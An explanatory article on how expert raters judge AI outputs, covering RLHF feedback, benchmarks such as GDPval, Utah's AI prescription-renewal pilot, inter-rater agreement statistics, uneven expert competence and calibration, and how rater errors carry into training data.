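# Experts as judges of AI outputs: uneven competence, bias for or against automation, and ways of combining ratings

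## How experts are used to check AI outputs

AI systems write legal memos, read X-rays, answer medical questions and renew prescriptions. Software can check some AI output, for example by testing whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Care plans and legal advice are much harder to check that way, so companies, researchers and regulators ask experts to judge them. A doctor might score an answer, pick the better of two answers, or say whether an answer is right. Someone who does this is a *rater*, and each item a rater judges (an X-ray, an essay, a model's answer to one question) is a *case*.

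The resulting score depends on the expert as well as the output. Experts know some parts of their field better than others, some grade more strictly than their colleagues, and some change their score when they learn that a machine did the work. Anyone who relies on expert ratings has to work out how much of a score comes from the output and how much from the rater.

### Three uses of expert ratings

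Developers use expert ratings to train models. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Its developer then adjusts it with human feedback. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

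OpenAI also collects more detailed feedback from over 260 physicians in 60 countries. According to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), these physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and suitable caution. OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer should meet, and uses these to measure and improve the model.

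This kind of expertise is expensive. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). But a developer may not need much of it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which about 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialized field. With so few examples, a single rater's habits can noticeably affect the model.

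Ratings also measure how good a finished model is. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built tasks from real work in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the relevant occupation read the request and then ranked unlabelled work by a human professional and by AI models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three graders judged every attempt. The graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human professional's 47.6% of the time.

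Requirements for raters vary between these projects. *GDPval*'s task writers needed at least four years in their occupation and had to pass an interview and a background check. The 45,796 ratings of AI answers in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) come from people on the survey platform Prolific who reported experience in an occupation and passed quality screens. In *UpBench* (2025), expert freelancers judge AI work against 5 to 20 criteria per job, and the project also stores their verdicts for later research on training.

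The remaining use is approval, in which an expert accepts or rejects a single output before it takes effect. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request during the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician did not agree, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure somewhat favours the system, because only disputed renewals got a second review, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The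 sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

Ratings like these can affect whether experts keep their role at all. Doctronic plans to have only 10% of decisions checked in the second phase and a random sample after that. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the program. Utah has since approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

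### The reference standard

To judge whether a rater or a machine got a case right, researchers need a *reference standard*, the answer that the study treats as correct. Sometimes a test supplies it. For example, a biopsy can usually settle whether a lump is cancer. In many fields no such test exists, or people apply it too selectively to be of much use.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. Most chest conditions have no definitive test. Where one exists, whether a patient gets it depends on what a radiologist recommended, so the tested patients are not a representative sample. The researchers therefore pooled the assessments of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, and used the result as their standard.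 They acknowledge that "accuracy" in their study means agreement with this panel. Their results were similar when they built the standard in other ways.

Clinicians in psychiatry have even less evidence to check an answer against. They rely on what patients report, observed behaviour and each other's judgement, and use biological tests mainly to rule out other explanations. For office work, evaluators can use a finished human job in place of a right answer. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) uses evaluators who compare each AI deliverable with one that a person produced for the same brief. The human version is an example of what success might look like, though a good solution could look quite different. Other researchers average several people's scores. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) averages scores from four coders who rated how far AI could do various job tasks, and includes the caveat that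 a human average is not ground truth.

A panel's pooled answer is usually more accurate than a single member's, because errors in different directions partly cancel. Errors that most members share remain. Using the panel's answer as the standard also limits what a study can detect. If an AI spots a faint sign of disease that all five specialists on a panel missed, the study counts the AI's finding as an error.

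### A simple model of a rating

It helps to split a rating into parts:

**rating = true quality + severity + label effect + error**

*Severity* is a rater's tendency to score everything lower or higher than other raters do. In this sum it is negative for a strict rater and positive for a lenient one. The *label effect* is the change in a rating caused only by telling the rater that the work came from an AI or a human. The error is whatever remains, and its typical size depends on both the rater and the case.

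In an invented example, a cardiologist scores an AI-written hospital discharge letter from 0 to 10. The letter deserves a 7. She marks everything about a point lower than her colleagues do, which brings it to 6. She also trusts the letter less because she knows an AI wrote it, which lowers the score by another half point. The patient's main problem is kidney disease, which is outside her field, and she mistakes a correct dose for a wrong one, which lowers the score by 1.5 more. The hospital sees only her final score of 4.

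The hospital makes a different mistake for each part it ignores. If it ignores severity, a system whose letters went to strict raters looks worse than one whose letters went to lenient raters. If it ignores the label effect, a comparison of AI letters with doctors' letters partly measures what the raters think of AI. If it ignores the error, it gives the cardiologist's view of a kidney case the same weight as a kidney specialist's. If it ignores differences in true quality between letters, it may conclude that a rater with a low average is harsh when she had received the worst letters.

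A single score cannot be separated into its parts, since it amounts to one equation with four unknowns. More scores help: several raters can score one letter, one rater can score many letters, and different raters can score the same letter with and without the AI label. Estimating the true quality from such data is a separate statistical problem, but simple averaging already reduces random error considerably. If the error is typically 1.5 points and the raters err independently, the average of nine raters has a typical error of 0.5, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. The effect of differences in severity shrinks in the same way if the hospital picks its raters at random. But if all nine take half a point off for the AI label, their average settles around 6.5 and stays there even with ninety more raters who do the same. Averaging does not remove a *shared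 bias*, which is an error in the same direction among most raters.

The model is a simplification, because a strict rater may be strict only about some things and cannot take another point off a letter that deserves a 0. For yes-or-no ratings, we can imagine that the rater arrives at the same sum and approves any output that passes a private threshold. The model's strongest assumption is that a single true quality exists, but the three psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues studied had different ideas of what a good answer is.

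### Measuring agreement

Researchers can't observe true quality directly, so they often start by measuring how closely raters' ratings of the same cases match. This is called *inter-rater agreement*, and four measures of it are common.

| Measure | What it is | Value of 1 | Value of 0 | Below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Share of cases on which raters give the same rating | Always the same (100%) | Never the same | Impossible |
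| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | Perfect agreement | No more agreement than chance would produce | Less agreement than chance would produce |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases | All of it | None of it | Scores for one case lie further apart than scores for different cases |
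| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement) | No disagreement | As much disagreement as if someone had shuffled the scores | More disagreement than that |

Percentage agreement is easy to misread because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two doctors each approve 90% of prescription renewals. If they decided at random, they would both approve 81% of the requests and both refuse 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and kappa is 0.5. In Utah, if the physicians' 69% agreement with the AI's refusals holds for all the requests it turned down, they agreed with the system on about 85% of all requests, and kappa is about 0.6. Even that is probably too high, because the physicians were reviewing a recommendation rather than deciding from scratch. For comparison, the trials of DSM-5,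 the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, produced kappas from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores and follows directly from the model above. If the standard deviation is 2 points for the true quality of the discharge letters, 1 point for severity and 1.5 points for error, the variances are 4, 1 and 2.25. Dividing the variance in quality by the total gives an ICC of 4 ÷ 7.25, or 0.55. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent; the psychiatrists' scores, taken together, had an ICC of 0.27. Some studies report the ICC for the average of several raters, which is higher (0.79 for three raters in this example) and not comparable with the figure for a single rater. The ICC also depends on how much the cases vary. If the same raters score letters whose true quality has a standard deviation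 of only 1 point, the ICC falls to 0.24, even though the raters judge just as well.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, missing scores and different kinds of scale. On an ordered scale, it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.80 as good and anything under 0.67 as too weak to support conclusions. Alpha can also be negative. If one rater gives every case a 4 and another gives every case a 2, alpha is close to −1, because the two differ on every case, while scores drawn at random from the common pool would match about half the time. Kappa for the same scores is 0, because it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own distribution of scores. A clearly negative alpha can therefore be a sign that raters are applying different standards, whereas careless scoring would tend to give a value near 0.

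Many developers skip this step. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most of those papers give no figures for rater agreement when describing their methods.

Even high agreement would not show that the experts' ratings are correct. If all raters take half a point off for the AI label, their scores shift together and neither the ICC nor alpha changes. If they all learned the same outdated rule about kidney doses, they will agree perfectly on the wrong answer. Automated graders that imitate experts have the same problem. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one that agreed with human graders 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between the humans themselves. This figure measures how well the grader predicts expert opinion, so the grader scores higher when it repeats the experts' mistakes.

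The same caution applies to Utah, where clinicians agree with the AI's recommendations as often as they agree with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. This is good evidence that the system behaves like an ordinary local doctor, but finding out whether its renewals help patients requires data on the patients themselves. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit. It had scheduled most of the outcome measures for the later phases, when doctors will no longer check every case.

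## Why competence differs between experts and between cases

The cardiologist in the invented example misjudged a kidney dose because it lay outside her field. On a letter about a heart attack, she might have made no mistake. We can describe this by treating competence as a function of both the rater and the case:

**c(r, x) = the probability that rater r judges case x correctly**

The case x can come from anywhere in the *input space*, the range of cases a system or an expert may face. A rater's *competence profile* is how c varies from case to case for that rater. Nobody can measure c for every possible case, so researchers usually sort cases into kinds and estimate a rater's accuracy on each kind.

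A single accuracy figure, such as 80%, blends four things together:

- average skill, or how well the rater tells good outputs from bad ones overall
- the competence profile, or how that skill varies from one kind of case to another
- the threshold, or how sure the rater needs to be before saying yes
- inconsistency, or how much the rater's verdict on the same case changes from day to day

### Two experts with the same average

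Suppose a hospital asks two doctors whether AI-written discharge letters are correct. Doctor A is a cardiologist and doctor B is a kidney specialist.

| | Heart letters | Kidney letters | Half of each | 90% heart letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 95% | 65% | 80% | 92% |
| Doctor B | 65% | 95% | 80% | 68% |
| Each letter goes to the stronger doctor | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

On an even mix of letters, both doctors are right 80% of the time, and a hospital that compared only their averages would treat them as interchangeable. If the hospital tested them mostly on heart letters, A would look far better than B, although neither doctor's knowledge had changed.

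Asking both doctors about every letter doesn't help much by itself. If the hospital tosses a coin whenever they disagree, its accuracy is the average of theirs, which is again 80%. Sending each letter to the doctor who is stronger on that kind of letter gives 95%. To do that, the hospital must recognise the kind of letter before anyone judges it and know how accurate each doctor is on each kind. Routing methods try to learn both from data.

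Some cases are hard for everyone. In *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* (2026), ten physicians looked at scans of nine cancers that emergency staff had missed. Each physician found two to four of them, and the researchers detected no significant difference between physicians. They attributed the misses mainly to the scans themselves, though nine cases are too few to rule out real differences in skill. If c is low for a case whichever rater we choose, routing it to a different rater will not help.

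### Skill and threshold

To give a yes-or-no verdict, a rater estimates how likely the output is to be good, then decides whether that likelihood meets her threshold. Her skill is how well she makes the estimate, and her threshold affects her verdicts as severity affects scores.

Two raters can have the same accuracy but different thresholds for approval. Suppose 50 of 100 outputs are good. A strict rater approves 35 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones, while a lenient rater approves 45 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones. Each gives 80 correct verdicts, but the lenient rater approves three times as many bad outputs. If 90 of the 100 outputs were good and each rater approved the same share of good and bad outputs as before, the lenient rater would be right 88 times and the strict rater 72 times.

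Medical researchers report two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick patients whom a doctor correctly identifies, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom the doctor correctly clears. A doctor who lowers her threshold for diagnosing disease gains sensitivity but loses specificity. Plotting this trade-off for every possible threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves a doctor along her own curve, and a more skilled doctor has a higher curve.

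Sensitivity and specificity can both vary widely between experts. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists who looked for 15 conditions on chest X-rays. Without AI help, their sensitivities ranged from 20.0% to 92.7% and their specificities from 81.5% to 99.2%.

Experts differ in how readily they diagnose a disease as well as in how skilled they are at detecting it. In *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* (2026), three radiologists with 8, 15 and 22 years' experience looked for tuberculosis on CT scans. The one with 22 years caught 84% of the tuberculosis cases, compared with 73% for the one with 8 years, but correctly cleared only 63% of the patients without tuberculosis, compared with 82%. From these figures we can't tell whether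 the more experienced radiologist is better at detecting tuberculosis or just diagnoses it more readily. The radiologist with 15 years did worse than the one with 8 years on both rates (69% and 74%), which suggests lower skill, although only 55 of the patients had tuberculosis.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found a way to separate skill from threshold in a much larger dataset. They studied 4,663,840 chest X-rays that 3,199 radiologists read for emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. An X-ray usually goes to whoever is on call, so over many cases, radiologists in the same place see a similar mix of patients. For each radiologist, they calculated a diagnosis rate, the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia, and a miss rate, the share not diagnosed at first but diagnosed within the next ten days.

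The test starts from the assumption that all radiologists are equally skilled and differ only in their thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia. If one of them lowers her threshold enough to diagnose one more patient, she misses one fewer case if that patient has pneumonia and the same number if not. Under this assumption, radiologists who diagnose more patients should miss fewer cases, or at worst equally many.

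The radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more. Differences in threshold alone cannot produce this pattern, so the radiologists must differ in skill. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Miss rates range from 0.2% at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th.

Chan and colleagues then fitted a model in which each radiologist gets a noisy impression of the patient's true condition and chooses a threshold for diagnosing pneumonia. The correlation between impression and truth averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. This explains why radiologists who diagnose more cases can also miss more. A radiologist with a noisier impression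 is less sure about more of her patients, and if missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, it makes sense for her to diagnose more of them, though she still misses more than a skilled colleague does.

In this model, skill explained 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the basic finding that radiologists who diagnose pneumonia more often also miss more cases does not. That finding does require patients to be assigned to radiologists more or less at random. The researchers checked this and found only small imbalances. They could not count patients who went to a hospital outside the system after their pneumonia was missed.

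This result suggests that making raters equally strict could do harm. If a hospital told all its radiologists to diagnose the same share of patients, the weaker ones would have to dismiss borderline cases that they can't judge well. Chan and colleagues calculated that such a rule could leave patients worse off, while improving radiologists' accuracy would bring much larger gains. A company that asks all its reviewers to approve the same share of AI outputs could have the same problem.

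Experts differ widely in how readily they accept AI output. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected about half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Acceptance rates had no clear relationship with years of experience. The variation probably reflects differences both in skill and in how much evidence each radiologist needs before diagnosing a clot, but rejection rates alone cannot separate the two.

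### Inconsistency

Experts are also inconsistent in their own judgements. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out the formula that best predicted that clinician's judgements from the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The formulas contained no information that the clinicians lacked. They did better because they applied each clinician's own weights the same way every time.

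Accuracy can also change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined data from people who sorted images into ten categories. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. Some of these 18 scored very low on attention checks and were probably answering at random. Another, who scored 8 out of 10 for attention, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Sorting images is much simpler than checking medical advice, so these results only hint at what might happen to a doctor who reviews letters all afternoon.

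The meaning of a figure like 65% depends on how consistent the expert is. Doctor A might get the same 35% of kidney letters wrong every time, because she learned a rule that doesn't fit them. Or she might have a 65% chance of being right on any kidney letter, depending on the day. The hospital can find out by slipping some letters into her pile twice. If her errors vary from day to day, the majority verdict of three independent attempts would be right 72% of the time, but repetition won't help if she makes the same mistakes each time.

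### What makes an expert strong on some cases

Specialisation is the most obvious reason experts are better at some tasks than others, but job titles can be too coarse to show these differences. Currie and Macleod (2018) show that doctors' skill at performing procedures is distinct from their skill at diagnosis. A surgeon might be excellent at an operation and mediocre at deciding who needs it. Judging an AI's recommendation to operate takes diagnostic skill, and a reputation for good operations may be little evidence of that.

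To explain how such skills develop, Kahneman and Klein drew on two rival traditions. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement fails, while Klein had long studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both regard skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind. This works only if the situation contains cues that predict the outcome and the expert has had a chance to learn them.

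Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some can spot a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive, even though they can't at first explain how. Researchers who interviewed them about particular incidents identified a range of cues, including some that were not yet in medical textbooks. Stock traders have little chance to develop this kind of intuition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

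Experts in many professions judge some parts of their work well and others poorly. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule among professionals. They cite a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations where experienced people judge well and occupations where they judge poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than they predict hail.

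The cases an expert sees in training also affect where they are competent. A firefighter with long experience of house fires may have no experience relevant to a skyscraper fire. Physicians occasionally meet diagnostic problems that are entirely new to them. In the pneumonia study, radiologists who read more chest X-rays were more skilled, and so were older radiologists. It seems better to ask experts how many relevant cases they have seen than how many years they have worked, because two radiologists with twenty years of experience each may have spent them on different parts of the body.

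Expertise also requires practice with immediate and accurate feedback, according to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*. Otherwise, an expert can become more confident but no more accurate. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

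Experts can get feedback on some kinds of error more easily than others. Once a patient starts antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia, so a radiologist can find out about missed cases more easily than about false alarms. Doctors who score an AI's answers to invented patients get even less feedback, since there is no patient to follow up. They bring clinical skills to this work but may not get better at it with practice.

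Experts can't always tell where their competence ends. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, even when that information is poor. An AI answer that is fluent and coherent but wrong could therefore inspire a lot of confidence. This is one reason to measure experts' competence profiles instead of asking experts to describe them.

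### Testing whether an expert knows something the machine does not

An expert sometimes judges a case better because she has information the machine lacks. A doctor can examine the patient and ask questions, while an algorithm may have only the electronic record. Comparing average accuracy can miss this advantage, because an expert may use the extra information well and still make more mistakes overall than the algorithm.

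Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for such extra information. They tried it on 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine facts about the patient to assess the same risk. It leaves out some relevant facts, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. The test has four steps:

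1. Find pairs of patients who are identical on all nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the physicians' decisions about the two patients.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffling many times (here, 1,000).
4. Check how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If physicians used only the nine facts, they would be choosing at random when they admitted one of two patients who were the same on all nine, and swapping the two decisions would make no difference on average. If the real decisions were better than almost all the shuffled ones, the physicians must have used other relevant information.

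Swapping the physicians' decisions changed the number of errors in only 44 of 1,000 identical pairs. In these 44, physicians had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Physicians had admitted the right patient in 42 of them, compared with about 22 expected by chance (p < 0.001). This is strong evidence that physicians had extra information, although it made a visible difference in few pairs.

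Judged by accuracy, the same physicians look unimpressive, since only 55% of their decisions were right. They admitted 86% of patients, but only about 42% of patients had an outcome that justified admission. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the bad outcomes, compared with the physicians' 99%. A hospital that considered only accuracy would instead choose a threshold of 7, which would have been right 79% of the time. Few doctors would accept that threshold, because it would have sent home 27% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome.

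One weakness is that admission can affect the outcome, because urgent treatment in hospital counted as a bad outcome. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment, and they also counted patients who came back within 30 days.

Knowing that physicians add something on average does not tell a hospital which patients they should see. When Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of these patients by the nine facts, they got 669 groups of identical patients, most with only a handful of members. That is too few to measure a physician's value in each group. They therefore moved from patients who are identical to patients who are alike for an algorithm's purposes. A group S counts as *indistinguishable* if, for every algorithm f in some chosen class,

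**|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α**

Here X is the recorded data, Y is the true outcome and α is a small number. The covariance measures how much the algorithm's predictions rise and fall with the truth. In an indistinguishable group, the algorithms in the class can do little to tell the patients apart. If an expert's answers rise and fall with the truth there, they contain information that the algorithms have missed. The researchers proved that a simple regression on the expert's answers, fitted separately in each group, then has a lower squared error than any algorithm in the class, by at least four times the square of the expert's covariance with the truth, minus 2α.

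Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied this idea to 500 chest X-rays. They compared three radiologists with eight algorithms from a public competition at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The reference standard was the majority vote of five other radiologists. Over all 500 patients, there was no significant difference between the radiologists and the algorithms. But all eight algorithms diagnosed atelectasis in the same 148 patients (29.6%). Within this group, the radiologists could still distinguish to some extent between patients with and without the condition, which was impossible from the algorithms' identical answers.

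The reported rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, and so was right about 107 patients. The algorithms flagged every patient as having a collapsed lung, so they were right about 106. The second radiologist was right about only 97. The researchers count the radiologists as better in this group because the study's measure gives no credit for flagging everyone.

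That seems a fair way to detect information, but it doesn't mean a hospital should let the radiologist overrule the algorithms. When the first radiologist saw no collapse, the chance of one fell from 72% to 49%, which might justify another test but would hardly justify sending the patient home. The radiologists also saw only the X-ray, so a doctor who could examine the patient might add more. But the algorithms are several years old, and newer ones may leave a smaller group of patients whom they can't tell apart.

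### Which experts gain from AI help

Experts also differ in how much they gain from an AI's advice. Yu and colleagues studied this with data from the radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues. The effect of AI help varied a great deal, with some radiologists' estimates improving and others getting worse. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and experience with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict it either, so the weaker radiologists were not consistently the ones who gained most.

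Measuring radiologists' skill and their improvement with AI on the same cases can make AI seem to help weaker radiologists more than it does. A radiologist who has an unlucky run of cases without AI will look unskilled, and when her luck returns to normal on the cases with AI, she will also look as if the AI helped her a lot. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship between skill and improvement when they measured both on the same cases, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Anyone who selects raters for extra training or AI help because of a poor test score should expect some of the same false improvement.

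Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the same experiment with all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, *calibration*, which is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 percentage points, and a smaller gap means better calibration. Like Yu and colleagues, Martin guarded against the effects of luck, measuring each radiologist's traits on cases other than the one used to measure improvement.

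| What Martin compared with improvement | Accuracy without AI | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | −0.34 points (p = 0.052) | not included |
| Both together | −0.69 points (p = 0.005) | +0.49 points (p = 0.026) |

Each figure is the change in improvement, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the trait. Radiologists gained more from AI when they were less accurate, holding calibration constant, and when they were better calibrated, holding accuracy constant. Looking at accuracy alone hides part of this pattern, because accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated and the two traits are associated with opposite changes in improvement. A plausible explanation is that people who are often wrong have more to gain from advice, but only if they can tell when to take it.

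I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

The average radiologist's accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, so all these effects are small. The calibration result keeps its direction but loses statistical significance with a different standard measure of calibration, or with an approximation of Yu and colleagues' 140 radiologists. Both analyses use the same experiment, so Martin's result refines the earlier one but does not independently confirm it.

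### What selection by approval leaves behind

Uneven competence directly affects training. Suppose a developer asks doctor A to check 2,000 AI answers, half about hearts and half about kidneys, and trains the next model on those she approves. The AI is wrong 20% of the time on both subjects. Doctor A correctly judges 95% of heart answers and 65% of kidney answers, and these rates are the same for good and bad answers.

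| | Heart answers | Kidney answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before checking | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong answers before checking | 200 | 200 |
| Correct answers approved | 760 | 520 |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 | 70 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 1.3% | 11.9% |

Checking improves both sets, and only 5.9% of all approved answers are wrong. The errors were evenly spread before checking, but 70 of the remaining 80 are about kidneys. The approved set also contains fewer kidney answers, so the next model gets less training on the subject as well as worse examples. If the developer then asks doctor A to test the new model, she will overlook many of the same errors.

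The X-ray study suggests how this might look with real experts. All eight algorithms diagnosed a collapsed lung in the 148 patients, and they were wrong about 28% of them. If the first radiologist had approved only the diagnoses that matched their own, 21% of the approved diagnoses would still have been wrong, compared with 26% for the third radiologist. These radiologists judged the X-rays without seeing the algorithms' answers, and people who review a machine's answer may behave differently.

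Training that rewards approved answers, instead of just filtering examples, has a similar weakness. On heart questions, doctor A approves 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so a correct answer is 90 percentage points more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one. On kidney questions, which doctor A knows less about, the difference is only 30 points, so training favours correct answers much less strongly.

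If a rater is right less than half the time, keeping only the answers she approves makes the set less accurate. This could happen with answers that contradict an outdated rule she still believes. At 40% accuracy, she would approve 320 of the 800 correct answers and 120 of the 200 wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers would rise from 20% to 27%.

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. If doctor A's mistakes on kidney answers vary randomly from day to day, having her recheck the approved ones would reduce the share of wrong answers from 11.9% to about 7%, but if she makes the same mistakes each time, the share would stay at 11.9%. Sending the approved answers to doctor B instead would reduce the share to 0.7%, provided that B's mistakes are unrelated to A's.

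## When experts disagree: error or different standards

So far, doctors A and B have disagreed about AI-written discharge letters only because one of them was wrong. They might also disagree when both have the facts right. Suppose a letter leaves out a rare side effect of a drug. Doctor A rejects it because she thinks patients should know every risk. Doctor B approves it because he thinks patients don't read long letters. They could settle a disagreement about a dose by checking a reference book, but not one about how much a good letter should include.

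If doctors disagree because one of them is wrong about a dose, the hospital needs to find out which one, but if they disagree because they have different standards, it needs to choose a standard or choose who decides.

### How much error a disagreement implies

If every case has a right answer, disagreement sets a minimum on how often experts are wrong. Suppose two experts give yes-or-no verdicts on the same cases and disagree on a share d of them. On each of those cases, exactly one expert is wrong. On the others, they are both right or both wrong. If b is the share of cases on which both are wrong, and e₁ and e₂ are the two experts' error rates, then

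**e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b**

The average error rate is therefore d/2 + b, which is at least d/2.

Two experts who disagree on 20% of cases must be wrong at least 10% of the time on average. One might be perfect and the other wrong on 20%, or each might be wrong on 10%. The average could also be much higher, reaching 90% if both were wrong on every case they agreed about.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, points out that disagreement proves that the experts can't both be perfect, while complete agreement rules out nothing. One of his examples is MT-Bench, in which judges pick the better of two chatbot answers or call a tie. Human experts agree on about 80% of these comparisons. Whenever two experts disagree, at least one must be wrong, so two who disagree on about 20% of comparisons have an average error rate of at least about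 10%, even with three possible verdicts.

How often two judges disagree gives only a minimum for their average error rate, and the real rate can be far higher. Corrada-Emmanuel lists 25 comparisons judged by both the benchmark's authors and the language model GPT-4. They disagreed on 11, which implies an average error rate of at least 22%. Their average error rate was 48% when measured against the votes of other human experts.

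All of this assumes there is a right answer. If doctors A and B disagree on 20% of letters only because A wants every side effect listed, each may be applying their own standard perfectly.

### Telling error from a difference of standards

Three questions help to show which kind of disagreement we are dealing with.

| Question | Suggests error | Suggests different standards | How it can mislead |
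|---|---|---|---|
| Does the disagreement shrink with more time, evidence or discussion? | Yes, someone spots a mistake | No, the experts accept the same facts but keep their verdicts | Experts may give in to a senior colleague |
| Does it follow a pattern by rater? | No, either expert may be the stricter one | Yes, the same expert is stricter on the same kind of case | An expert who learned a wrong rule repeats the same error |
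| Can each expert state a coherent rule? | No, or the expert's verdicts break the rule | Yes, and the rule predicts verdicts on new cases | Experts can make up a rule afterwards, and a wrong rule can be coherent |

A doctor with an outdated rule about kidney doses would look like someone with a different standard on the last two questions, so it also helps to ask what would show the rule to be wrong. Researchers can check a dosing rule against what happens to patients. Doctor B's standard also rests partly on a prediction they can check, that patients won't read long letters. If a trial showed that patients do read them, he might change his mind. If he didn't, his disagreement with doctor A would probably be about what letters are for.

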